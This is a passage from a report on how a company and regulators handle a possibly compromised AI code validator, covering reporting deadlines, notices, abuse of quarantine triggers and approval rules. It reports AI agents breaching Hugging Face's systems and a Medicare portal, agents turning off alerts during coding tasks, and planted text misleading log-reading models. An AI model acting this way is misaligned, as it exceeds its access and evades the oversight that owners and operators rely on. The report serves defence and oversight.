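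One of California's categories that AI laboratories particularly need to watch covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A validator that knowingly approved unsafe work by copies of itself might qualify, but one that somebody steered with hidden text probably wouldn't, because the model deceived nobody. Developers could therefore have different duties even if their validators approved the same dangerous action, and investigators may need weeks to learn which case they have.

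Many guides still give August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's reporting duty, including the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), which both predate the postponement. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow in August 2028. In the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers say that late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight made compliance harder than expected.

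Article 73 is not in the chapter that Cuatrecasas describes as postponed, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. On that reading, it has no practical effect before December 2027.

When the duty takes effect, the supervising authority will depend on who built the validator. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the published Omnibus, gives the European Commission's AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model or by a company in the same corporate group. A bank that builds its validator on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority.

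### American rules and bills still pending

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. CISA estimated that its proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

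Under the rule's wording, the cause of a compromise matters. According to the National Law Review, a cyber incident has to "actually jeopardize" information or a system "without lawful authority". An intruder's tampering with a hospital's validator meets that definition, but a defect that the model learned in training probably doesn't, however much damage it causes. CISA's new voluntary reporting form has a similar bias. It includes questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders, but a model with a bad disposition fits none of those four categories.

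Other American reporting duties already apply. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors must report a cyber incident to the Department of War within 72 hours. Listed companies must disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material.

Congress is also considering a bill specific to AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require operators of the largest systems to report within 15 days when a system conceals its actions from a monitor, subverts a monitor or changes safety restrictions without permission. If the Department of Homeland Security ordered a shutdown, the operator would have to preserve the model's weights and records and notify users as far as practicable. The bill also asks the department to consider requiring operators to be able to move work that depends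 on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. The bill covers only systems that an operator offers to others, that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The invented company's validator would therefore be outside it unless a large laboratory supplied the model.

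The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face intrusion, even though that intrusion began in a structured test. The mismatch may have arisen because the sponsors' published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The exclusion is a serious gap for AI validators, since laboratories use them as graders and monitors in such tests.

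A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department. PYMNTS reports that they would have seven days to report certain dangerous incidents. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change state deadlines too. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, but Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its two sponsors now proposes keeping state laws that give more protection.

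### When the clock starts

The deadlines start at different moments. The GDPR's 72 hours begin when an organisation becomes "aware" of a breach. European data protection authorities take this to mean reasonable certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. Under CISA's proposed rule, the deadline starts when the organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start at discovery, and the four days for listed companies start only when the company decides that the incident is material.

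The AI Act requires a provider to report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that a link is reasonably likely. In most cases, the provider must report no later than 15 days after anyone responsible becomes aware of the incident. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

The 15-day deadline in Article 73 can start when the customer learns of an incident, because it runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware. A hospital that notices harm and waits a week before calling its vendor may have used up nearly half of the vendor's time. Contracts should require both sides to tell each other about incidents the same day.

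It helps for the invented company to separate whether its validator is compromised from whether anything the validator approved has harmed someone. The 2.5% after one alarm and the 39% after two are probabilities of compromise, but most notification deadlines depend on harm. The company could therefore be certain that its validator is compromised and have nothing to report, or have a reportable breach while it still thinks the validator is probably sound.

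That gives a company a reason not to look very hard, but avoiding the search would be unwise because a regulator can ask what the company should have found and when. The company should log the time of each alarm, what its staff believed at that point and what they did next. If they investigated promptly, the log will be evidence of that.

The AI Act also bars a provider that is investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause until it has told the authorities. Isolating a validator and keeping it intact should satisfy this rule, but retraining it before telling the authorities would violate it.

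### One validator, two outcomes

In both versions of the invented incident below, the company quarantines its validator at noon on day 9, and the re-check finds a live change that removes a permission check.

In the version with nothing to report, the change affects an internal display that holds only made-up test data. Complete access logs show that nobody outside the company opened it. No personal data has leaked, no service has stopped, and the code is not in any product. The company still tells its managers and the vendor, offers the failed test cases to other operators, and records why it decided not to notify a regulator.

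In the reportable version, the change exposes a customer database. The company provides cloud services in the EU and is large enough for NIS2 to apply.

| Time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Day 9, 12:00 | The company quarantines the validator. It knows of no harm to anyone, so no clock starts |
| Day 10, 09:00 | The re-check finds the exposed database, and engineers close it |
| Day 10, 15:00 | Access logs show that an outsider downloaded the records of 60,000 customers on day 8 |
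| Day 11, 15:00 | NIS2 early warning due |
| Day 13, 15:00 | GDPR notice and fuller NIS2 notification due |
| One month after the fuller notification | NIS2 final report due |

NIS2 also covers incidents that could cause considerable damage, so its reporting period may have started at 09:00, before anybody knew of the download. Arguing for a later start would gain the company only six hours, so it should use the earlier time and send the early warning by 09:00 on day 11.

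The 60,000 customers need a notice as well. The GDPR requires one without undue delay when a breach is likely to put people at high risk, as it would if the records included passwords or bank details. If the same flaw were in software that customers install, and attackers were exploiting it there, the Cyber Resilience Act would also require a warning within 24 hours.

Missing logs can make the first version more like the second. If the display did hold real customer data and the company had deleted the access records, it could no longer show that nobody had looked at the data. The GDPR requires an organisation to notify unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

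### What a first notice should contain

Not knowing the cause of an incident is no reason to delay reporting it. The EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, and the GDPR lets an organisation supply the details in stages. A NIS2 early warning mainly has to indicate whether the incident may be malicious and whether it could affect other countries.

Readers of an early notice may mistake a guess for a finding. The company can reduce this risk by separating facts, inferences and unknowns, as in this notice from day 10 of the reportable version.

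| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Facts | A change to our software let outsiders read customer records. Someone downloaded 60,000 of them on day 8. An AI system had approved the change. We closed the hole on day 10 and no longer use that system's approvals. |
| Inferences | We think the AI system became unreliable after day 0, when it last passed a full test. This may change. |
| Unknowns | We don't know why it approved the change, who took the records or whether other changes have similar faults. |
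| What to do | Change your password, and change it anywhere else you use it. |
| Next update | By noon on day 12, even if we have learned nothing new. |

The notice to customers contains no blame, and it includes little about the validator because customers need to know what happened to their records. The vendor and other operators need a different version, with the model's name, its settings and the kind of case it gets wrong.

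Hugging Face published a good first notice on 16 July 2026, within days of detecting the intrusion into its systems. It reported that the attack had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, and that it was still assessing whether customers' data was affected. It made a stronger claim about its published software packages, which it said it had checked and verified as clean. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity.

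Hugging Face did make one wrong inference. It wrote that it didn't know which model had powered the attack, but it offered only two possibilities, a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one, and concluded that no usage policy had restrained the attacker in either case. OpenAI's agents were in fact running on OpenAI's own models, including an unreleased one without the standard safety filters. The mistake did little harm, but naming a suspect company on the same reasoning could have done a lot of harm.

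### DigiNotar, Hugging Face and Medicare

Three cases show how differently operators can handle notification. None involved a compromised AI validator, although DigiNotar's work was close to a validator's.

| Operator | Knew of the incident | Told outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 19 July 2011 | 30 August 2011 | 42 days |
| Hugging Face | Week of 13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | About 3 days at most |
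| OpenAI, on Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 1 day |
| OpenAI, on the Medicare portal | 11 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 30 days |

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and the Dutch government was among its customers. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked those it could find and brought in outside auditors, but it did not tell the public or browser makers.

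DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate, which let its holder impersonate Google. From 4 August, attackers used that certificate on a large scale against people in Iran and could then read their email. Fox-IT, a security company that later investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the false certificate, more than 99% of them Iranian. An Iranian user raised the alarm after seeing a browser warning. DigiNotar's parent company confirmed the intrusion on 30 August, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

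The parent company defended the silence by citing the auditors' conclusion in July that DigiNotar had revoked every false certificate. If that had been true, disclosure would have frightened customers without protecting anyone. But DigiNotar knew that an intruder had been able to issue certificates at will, so it should have allowed for one that its search had missed. Telling browser makers would have given them 16 days to guard against such a certificate before the large-scale interception began. The invented company would be in the same position if it reversed the bad approvals it had found and told nobody about the rest of the exposure window.

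Late notice also hurt organisations that had done nothing wrong. Dutch public services still depended on DigiNotar's certificates when browser makers moved to block them, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request to give those services time to switch. Six weeks of warning would have let them switch in an orderly way.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems before it knew who was responsible, and reported it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI did not disclose which data its agents had accessed, how long they had access before anyone detected them, or which software they had exploited. The companies' accounts also differed. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability,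 while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that ran code in its processing system.

OpenAI's reason was that it was still investigating, and it promised more details when it finished. That is a fair reason for omitting the software's name if the maker had not yet fixed the flaw. It is a weaker reason for omitting the length of access, which OpenAI could have given as an estimate. An attacker's logs and a victim's logs record different parts of an attack, so the differences between the two accounts don't show that either company was dishonest. A first notice should therefore state which records it is based on.

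Hugging Face published its account before it knew who was responsible, which probably helped to identify the culprit. OpenAI credits an internal alert on 19 July, but by then its investigators could read a public description of an intrusion that matched what they were seeing. Hugging Face's early report to the police became awkward when the suspect turned out to be another company's experiment. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. This awkwardness is a minor drawback of reporting early. A company that reports an intrusion to the police should describe what happened and leave the question of intent open.

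OpenAI's one-day delay looks excellent in the table partly because the count starts when the company recognised the incident, after it had missed earlier signals. Counting from recognition favours operators that are slow to recognise an incident, because it leaves out the time before they do.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had accessed the Australian health-services portal, and another 30 to tell the Australian government. In October, OpenAI's response was publicly criticized as "not good enough".

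There are plausible reasons for the 30-day delay, but they justify waiting days, not a month. OpenAI was reviewing months of its agents' activity after the Hugging Face intrusion, and it may have wanted to establish what this agent had reached before calling a foreign government. A wrong report to a health service could also cause needless alarm. However, the government had its own logs and could have answered some of the questions faster than OpenAI. Until the government knew about the access, it also couldn't fix the vulnerability or decide whether it had to notify anyone.

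If the invented company finds that a change its validator approved has reached somebody else's system, it should call the system's owner as soon as it knows who that is, even if it can give only a date, an account name and a list of what it doesn't know.

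## How the response can be set off falsely or abused

Somebody could misuse the procedures that let a company remove a compromised validator within minutes to remove a sound one. The invented company's policy of acting on a single alarm makes sense when alarms arise by accident, but it also means that a person can get the validator removed by deliberately causing one alarm.

### False triggers that halt work

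A false trigger can occur without an attacker. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers gave models from six providers up to 1,024 short encyclopedia texts at a time, and two providers' content filters rejected some of the requests. A single unacceptable paragraph could block a request of 126,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the error message didn't show which paragraph had caused it. The researchers had to find the paragraph by resubmitting smaller and smaller batches, and their first search took 105 requests.

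One of the filters was also inconsistent, letting a prompt through twice and then blocking it ten times in a row. The researchers therefore trusted a block immediately but trusted a pass only after three in a row. The invented company could use the same rule before it restores a suspect validator. A compromised validator would pass one set of fifty known-answer tests about 5% of the time but, if the results are independent, would pass three fresh sets in a row only about once in 9,000 attempts.

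A company that rents its validator can mistake a refusal from the vendor's filter for a broken validator. In the coding-agent tests in *Permission Denied* (2026), providers' safety systems ended some attempts at a task while identical attempts went ahead. The company should count refusals, timeouts and wrong verdicts separately, or a vendor's filter could trigger a quarantine when the model is working properly. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that outsiders can also deliberately overload a shared AI guardrail, which delays other agents' work or, if the guardrail fails open, lets unsafe actions through.

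### Allergy attacks

Security researchers described deliberate false triggers twenty years ago. Some networks then had systems that examined suspicious traffic, worked out a pattern that identified a new worm (a self-spreading program), and blocked everything that matched. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an attacker could lead such a system to produce a pattern that matched ordinary traffic, so that it cut off the network's own users.

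Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argued that testing each new pattern against a stored collection of normal traffic before using it doesn't solve the problem. They presented two attacks that such a check can't stop when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. The invented company could make a similar mistake by testing its trigger only on last year's records, which show how often the trigger fires by accident but little about how easily somebody could set it off on purpose.

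Later work found the same weakness in defences for language models. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that cause a safeguard to misclassify a user's legitimate requests as harmful, which locks the user out.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tested text that a web page can show to an AI agent to make it stop. Without the text, an agent completed 78.66% of 250 harmless tasks. Two of the four methods reduced this to 0.80% and 1.60%, and the least disruptive of the effective ones still reduced it to about 22%. These methods stopped agents because they had read the page, whatever they were doing. The paper concludes that a usable kill switch has to depend on the agent's task. A quarantine trigger should likewise depend as far as possible on the validator's own verdicts, not on how alarming its surroundings look.

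### Forcing a switch to a weaker backup

A false trigger can also help someone get bad changes approved by forcing a switch to a backup that misses more of them. If the validator misses 5% of bad changes and the backup misses 15%, the switch triples the chance that a bad change gets through. Over *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*, where *m* is the miss rate.

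| Bad changes submitted | At least one passes the validator | At least one passes the backup | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | 1.5 |

The ratio falls because a persistent attacker would probably succeed even without the switch, although the average number of bad changes that pass still triples. A stronger backup limits what an abuser can gain by forcing the switch. If the backup missed only 6% of bad changes, the chance of a single one passing would rise from 5% to 6%, which would hardly be worth the risk of discovery.

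There are two exceptions. If the gate releases low-consequence changes unread during a quarantine, a bad change of that kind passes every time instead of one time in twenty. And somebody who already knows of a change that the validator blocks and the backup approves can get it through during a quarantine, whatever the average miss rates are. The company should keep the backup's verdicts from submitters until the backup has authority, so that nobody can look for such a change in advance.

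The company can reduce the gain further by running a sealed copy of the suspect validator alongside the backup and sending anything the copy blocks to a person. The copy can't approve changes, but after one alarm it is probably still uncompromised, so its objections are useful. It would block about 200 of the 40,000 daily changes, including about 20 that the gate would otherwise release unread. Checking all the blocked changes would take two-thirds of the reviewers' time, and a compromised copy could waste that time by blocking good changes.

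If a company rents its validator, the vendor's system may switch it to another model without the company asking. *Permission Denied* also records vendors' systems rerouting requests to a fallback model. The company's acceptance tests would not have covered that model, so its gates should hold any verdict from a model it hasn't approved.

### Who can push the count up?

Homaei and colleagues' October 2026 simulation of a drone swarm includes an automatic switch. A language model selects which ground sensors three drones should visit, and several checks look for suspicious sensor reports and unsafe schedules. If the checks reject something in at least four of the last five time slots, a simple fixed scheduler takes over. It runs for at least three slots, and the language model returns only after three clean slots in a row.

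Switching to the fixed scheduler reduced data loss when an attacker altered the reports in transit. The scheduler ran in 93.3% of slots, and 2.24 times as many data packets were lost as normal, compared with 3.13 times with no defence. Rejecting the altered reports without switching raised the loss to 5.61 times the normal level, because the language model kept working from old data.

Homaei and colleagues call the rule "itself exploitable" because a careful attacker can stay below the threshold and avoid triggering the switch. They don't examine the opposite abuse, in which someone raises the count to trigger the switch, so the analysis in the next two paragraphs does not come from their paper.

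Anyone who can damage reports in transit could force the swarm onto its backup. They wouldn't need a key or any knowledge of the schedule, because the first check rejects any report whose authentication code doesn't match, whatever the report contains. The three-slot rule stops the swarm from switching back and forth, but it also makes it easier to keep the swarm on its backup than to put it there, since one rejection interrupts the run of clean slots needed to switch back.

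It seems better here to accept a forced switch to the fixed scheduler, which is a tolerable backup. If the designers instead chose not to count rejections that an outsider can cause, the swarm would keep using old data during a real attack, which produced the worst result in the simulation.

The invented company can ask the same question about each of its triggers.

| Trigger | Who could set it off falsely |
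|---|---|
| Missed known-answer tests | Whoever writes, labels or delivers the cases |
| A changed fingerprint | Anyone who can edit the file or the record of approved fingerprints |
| Disagreement with the backup | Anyone who can submit changes, and whoever runs the backup |
| Suspicious log entries | Anyone whose text ends up in the logs |
| Reports of harm | Anyone who can send a report |

Logs are a particular problem when an AI system reads them, because text planted in them can mislead it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested this on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Crude commands to ignore its instructions failed when the model was classifying events, but subtler manipulation worked, and summaries were the most vulnerable. Some attacks succeeded under all of the study's four defences. An AI-written summary of the logs is a good reason to run more tests, but it shouldn't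 be enough on its own to remove a validator.

### Alarms that people stop believing

The company's daily test produces about 14 false alarms a year. If a badly labelled set of cases, or someone trying to cause trouble, adds another false alarm each week, the total rises to about 66. Staff will probably start to treat alarms as a nuisance. If they act on only 60% of them, the chance of catching a compromise on a given day falls from 95% to 57%.

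The company may also respond by making the alarm less sensitive. Raising the threshold from six misses to eight would remove most of the accidental false alarms, but it would reduce the chance of catching a compromise that day to 81%. Somebody who can only trigger false alarms could therefore get the company to weaken its detection. Before changing the threshold, the company should find out where the extra alarms come from and repair or replace that source.

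A filter can also block real warnings, as happened during the Trivy incident. People posted warnings about the compromised scanner on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and the site's software automatically blocked them. A moderator explained that the site had banned the address of the GitHub account the warnings linked to, because spam bots had previously submitted links to it. The moderators hadn't seen the warnings, or hadn't realised how important they were. After a user wrote to complain, they put the story on the front page. There is no sign that the attackers planned this. A company that mutes a noisy source of alarms needs another way for alarms from that source to reach a person.

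### How attackers interfered with Trivy's responders

Trivy's attackers also interfered with the response. According to InfoQ's *Open Source Security Tool Trivy Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (2026), they deleted earlier discussions in which the maintainers had disclosed the incident, and flooded other threads with spam to delay the repair.

According to a timeline by ramimac (2026), 96 spam accounts posted generic praise in the main incident discussion within about 30 seconds at 00:08 UTC on 20 March. Aqua Security had identified the attack three and a half hours earlier, but one of the poisoned add-ons stayed dangerous for another five and a half hours after the spam appeared. During that time, anyone checking the discussion to find out whether they were affected had to search through the spam for the answer.

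Deleting the discussions did less damage than it might have, because people had already copied the useful parts. StepSecurity (2026), a security company, reconstructed the attack partly from technical indicators that responders shared before the incident discussion disappeared. The invented company should post its updates in at least two places, only one of which uses the accounts and systems under investigation. It should also limit who can write in the responders' coordination channel and give everyone else a separate place for questions.

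The first attack on Trivy, at the end of February, removed code and releases from its GitHub repository. Robert writes in *trivy github repository wiped by ai bot* that he first took this for maintenance or Aqua's own incident response. Responders do take systems offline without warning, so staff may make the same mistake when an intruder switches off a validator. Every emergency action should therefore carry an incident number that staff can check in a system the validator's administrators don't control.

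### Removing an inconvenient validator

There seems to be no public case of an employee faking an alarm to get rid of an AI validator, so the insider risk described here is inferred. The validator blocks 200 changes a day, and each block delays someone. A team might want it quarantined to meet a launch date, or because the team has built a competing validator.

An insider can set off the response falsely without breaking into anything. Somebody who writes known-answer tests can label a few safe changes as dangerous, so that the validator appears to miss them. An honest person can have much the same effect by reading every ambiguous result as proof that the rival team's validator is bad. The insider may also be an AI agent, like those at OpenAI that turned off alerts during coding tasks.

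Signs of possible abuse include an alarm from a team whose work the validator has just blocked, test cases changed shortly before the alarm, and a quarantine that nobody tries to end. None of these proves bad faith, and a team whose work is blocked is also well placed to notice when the validator goes wrong. The company should take the alarm seriously but have a different team run the second test with its own cases.

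### Emergency access, evidence and reports to authorities

During an incident, a few people gain the power to change every gate, open logs full of private messages and passwords, and copy the validator's weights. Someone who wants any of these powers has a reason to start an incident or keep one open. An investigator could also use the logs to look into a colleague who has nothing to do with the validator.

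Emergency accounts should expire after a few hours and work only for a named incident. Investigators can usually begin with the verdicts, times and fingerprints, and ask for the contents of particular cases when they need them. The evidence custodian should record every copy and confirm that people have deleted the ones they no longer need. A legal hold needs regular review, or a doubtful alarm could become an excuse to keep users' messages for years.

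A report to the police or a regulator can hurt the person it accuses even if it later proves wrong. A manager might report a "sabotaged" validator to discredit the person who built it, or a company might use a confidential warning to other operators to damage a rival vendor. But nobody accused in a report should be able to stop it, because a guilty manager would do so. The company can let a lawyer outside the team decide whether to report, and staff should remain free to contact a regulator themselves.

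### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that need two independent sources | One person or one bad set of tests removing the validator | Some compromises show up in only one source |
| Automation limited to reversible steps | A false alarm destroying evidence or publishing an accusation | Other steps wait until people are available |
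| Approval by two people | One person acting alone | Delay in a true emergency |
| Expiry and review of each quarantine | A temporary arrangement becoming permanent | Work stops if the review is late |
| Limits on repeated switching | Somebody wearing down staff and gates with one switch after another | The company may get stuck with the weaker validator |
| Logs that responders can't alter | Responders covering up what they did | Storage, privacy risks and another system that can fail |

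Suppose the company adds a second, independent set of daily tests, written by another team and as good as the first. If it acted only when both sets raised an alarm on the same day, false triggers would fall from about 14 a year to one every two years. It would still catch about 91% of compromises that day, compared with 95% with the first set alone. These figures assume a fault that both sets can detect. Under a strict two-source rule, the company would never act on a backdoor revealed only by one customer's report. It is better to let one source start a short hold and require a second for a longer quarantine.

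The permission to work without a quarantined validator should expire, but the quarantine itself should not. If the quarantine expired, a compromised validator could regain its authority simply because nobody had looked at it. Under the mixed rule, the permission to release 20,000 changes a day unread could lapse every 24 hours unless someone outside the response team renews it. A person who faked the alarm to get work released then couldn't benefit for long. If the reviewer is late to renew the permission, those 20,000 changes wait.

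A limit on switching between validators might allow two switches a week without special approval. After that, both validators have to approve high-consequence changes until a person has reviewed the pattern of switches. This reduces the risk of getting stuck with the weaker validator, but every sound change that either validator wrongly blocks will have to wait for a person.

Homaei and colleagues kept a hash-chained log of what each check decided and what the swarm then did. The log matched the stored digests in all 180 runs that used it, so the bookkeeping worked, but this doesn't show that the log would reveal tampering by a dishonest administrator. To detect that, the company has to keep the latest hash where its responders can't change it. The log also shouldn't be able to block the gates, as Let's Encrypt's new log connection once blocked its certificates.

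### One person or two

Two-person approval makes it much harder for one employee to remove a validator out of spite or by mistake. The second person can also question the evidence, such as why the only failed tests came from the team with a launch planned. But the second person may be asleep, which delays the response while a real emergency continues.

The harm from waiting for a second approver depends on the validator. If the approver takes 20 minutes to answer, the invented company's code reviewer approves about 550 more changes. With two dangerous changes a day, one would get through during that wait in about one of every 36 real emergencies. The same delay is riskier with an agent monitor, because agents keep acting in the meantime, as OpenAI's did on 19 July.

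OpenAI sets the opposite default for its most severe alerts, requiring a pause unless its teams can disprove the alarm within 30 minutes. The drawback is that a confusing false alarm is almost as likely to cause a pause as a real one. This seems acceptable for a training run, where a pause mainly wastes time and computing power. It would be a poor rule for a validator whose shutdown would stop a hospital's work, unless people there were ready to take over.

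The invented company can let one person hold the gates for an hour, since an hour's backlog is easy to clear. Two people must approve any longer hold, and any step that releases work unread, restores the validator or deletes evidence. If the second person doesn't answer in time, the gates keep holding. One employee could still get around the one-hour limit by starting a new hold every hour, so a second hold by the same person within a day should need approval from the start.

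The two people should come from different teams, preferably with different managers. The company should also record how often the second person refuses, because someone who has approved all 100 requests they received may not be reading them.

### Who has the authority

The Coalition for Secure AI has a table that divides five tasks among an incident commander, an engineer, the legal team and the communications staff. It offers the table as an example to adapt.

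| Task | Accountable | Does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | Engineer |
| Investigate | Engineer | Engineer |
| Write the report afterwards | Incident commander | Engineer |

This arrangement is quick and clear, but it works better for an honest team than for a divided one. A commander who orders a needless quarantine is accountable for the report on whether it was needed, and the engineer who investigated writes that report. The table also has no row for returning a model to service or granting emergency access, although the coalition elsewhere recommends leadership approval at key stages of recovery. The invented company should add both rows and assign the report to someone who had no part in the response.

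Software can enforce some of these limits when AI systems help with the response. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two models to draft response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector security centre. The models could choose from five actions, two of which, isolating a machine and restoring one, needed approval. Each model wrote one set of plans with the policy in its instructions and one without.

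| Plans that broke an approval rule | Without the policy text | With the policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same policy text helped one model slightly and made the other much worse. A fixed program then compared each plan with the rules and removed 466 unapproved actions from the 800 plans. Of these, 431 would have restored a machine and 35 would have isolated one. The analysts who handled the incidents had taken none of the removed actions. This is good evidence for putting approval rules in a program instead of in a prompt.

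The study is weaker evidence that the program improves a response, because nobody carried out the plans. An unapproved isolation may have been the right step in an incident. In a validator incident, the program should hold such a step for a person to decide on instead of deleting it, an option Barbieri and colleagues also provide. One of their rules requires responders to collect evidence before restoring a machine, but no plan in the study broke that rule, so it wasn't tested.

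A similar boundary can control AI systems that act on their own. In *PocketAgents* (2026), defensive agents can't change anything directly. They submit a report in a fixed format, and a separate program checks it before blocking any traffic. In 18 trials, the program carried out 13 blocks and rejected four malformed reports, and in the remaining trial the agent validly chose to take no action. Rejecting a malformed report during an attack leaves the attack running, so the program should alert a person whenever it rejects one.

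### Drills and measures

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an invented incident every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time. It also recommends technical drills in which staff practise and time containment and recovery. These exercises should include false triggers. If the validator is compromised in every drill, staff will learn that quarantine is always right and will get no practice at ending a quarantine.

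The invented company could use a sound validator in half of its drills. The team wouldn't know which drills these were, and would have to contain the validator, run fresh tests and decide whether to restore it. One drill could fill the incident channel with spam. In another, a senior manager could ask an engineer to skip the second approval because of a launch, which is probably how the two-approval rule would most often fail in practice.

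Drills can lead staff to dismiss a real alarm as an exercise. Someone outside the response team should keep a list of planned drills and answer questions about it at any hour. Staff should treat any alarm that isn't on the list as real.

*Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response* (Abid and Nanda, 2025) proposes two measures that the company could use. They are meant for cases where attackers misuse AI tools, and the paper tests them only in two simulated scenarios.

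containment latency = time of containment − time of detection

forensic coverage = pieces of evidence investigators can retrieve ÷ pieces they need

They rate containment within 10 minutes as good and anything over 20 minutes as poor. They rate an evidence score of 80% or more as good and one below 60% as poor. They acknowledge that there is no public benchmark for the evidence score, and the time limits also look like rough guides. By this scale, OpenAI would be rated poor for containing an incident exactly at its 30-minute limit. On 19 July, it took 334 minutes to begin stopping the runs.

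The first measure, containment time, reflects only speed, so a team that quarantined its validator at every alarm would score very well no matter how much work it stopped needlessly. The company should therefore also record how many quarantines were needless and how long it took to restore a sound validator after each one. Repeated false alarms caused by an insider would show up in those figures but not in the containment times.

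The evidence score can also mislead because it counts every item equally. Abid and Nanda list five kinds of evidence as a minimum, including the model's version, the prompts and responses, and the times. An investigator with one item of each kind except the version would score 80%, which counts as good, but couldn't tell which model gave the verdicts.
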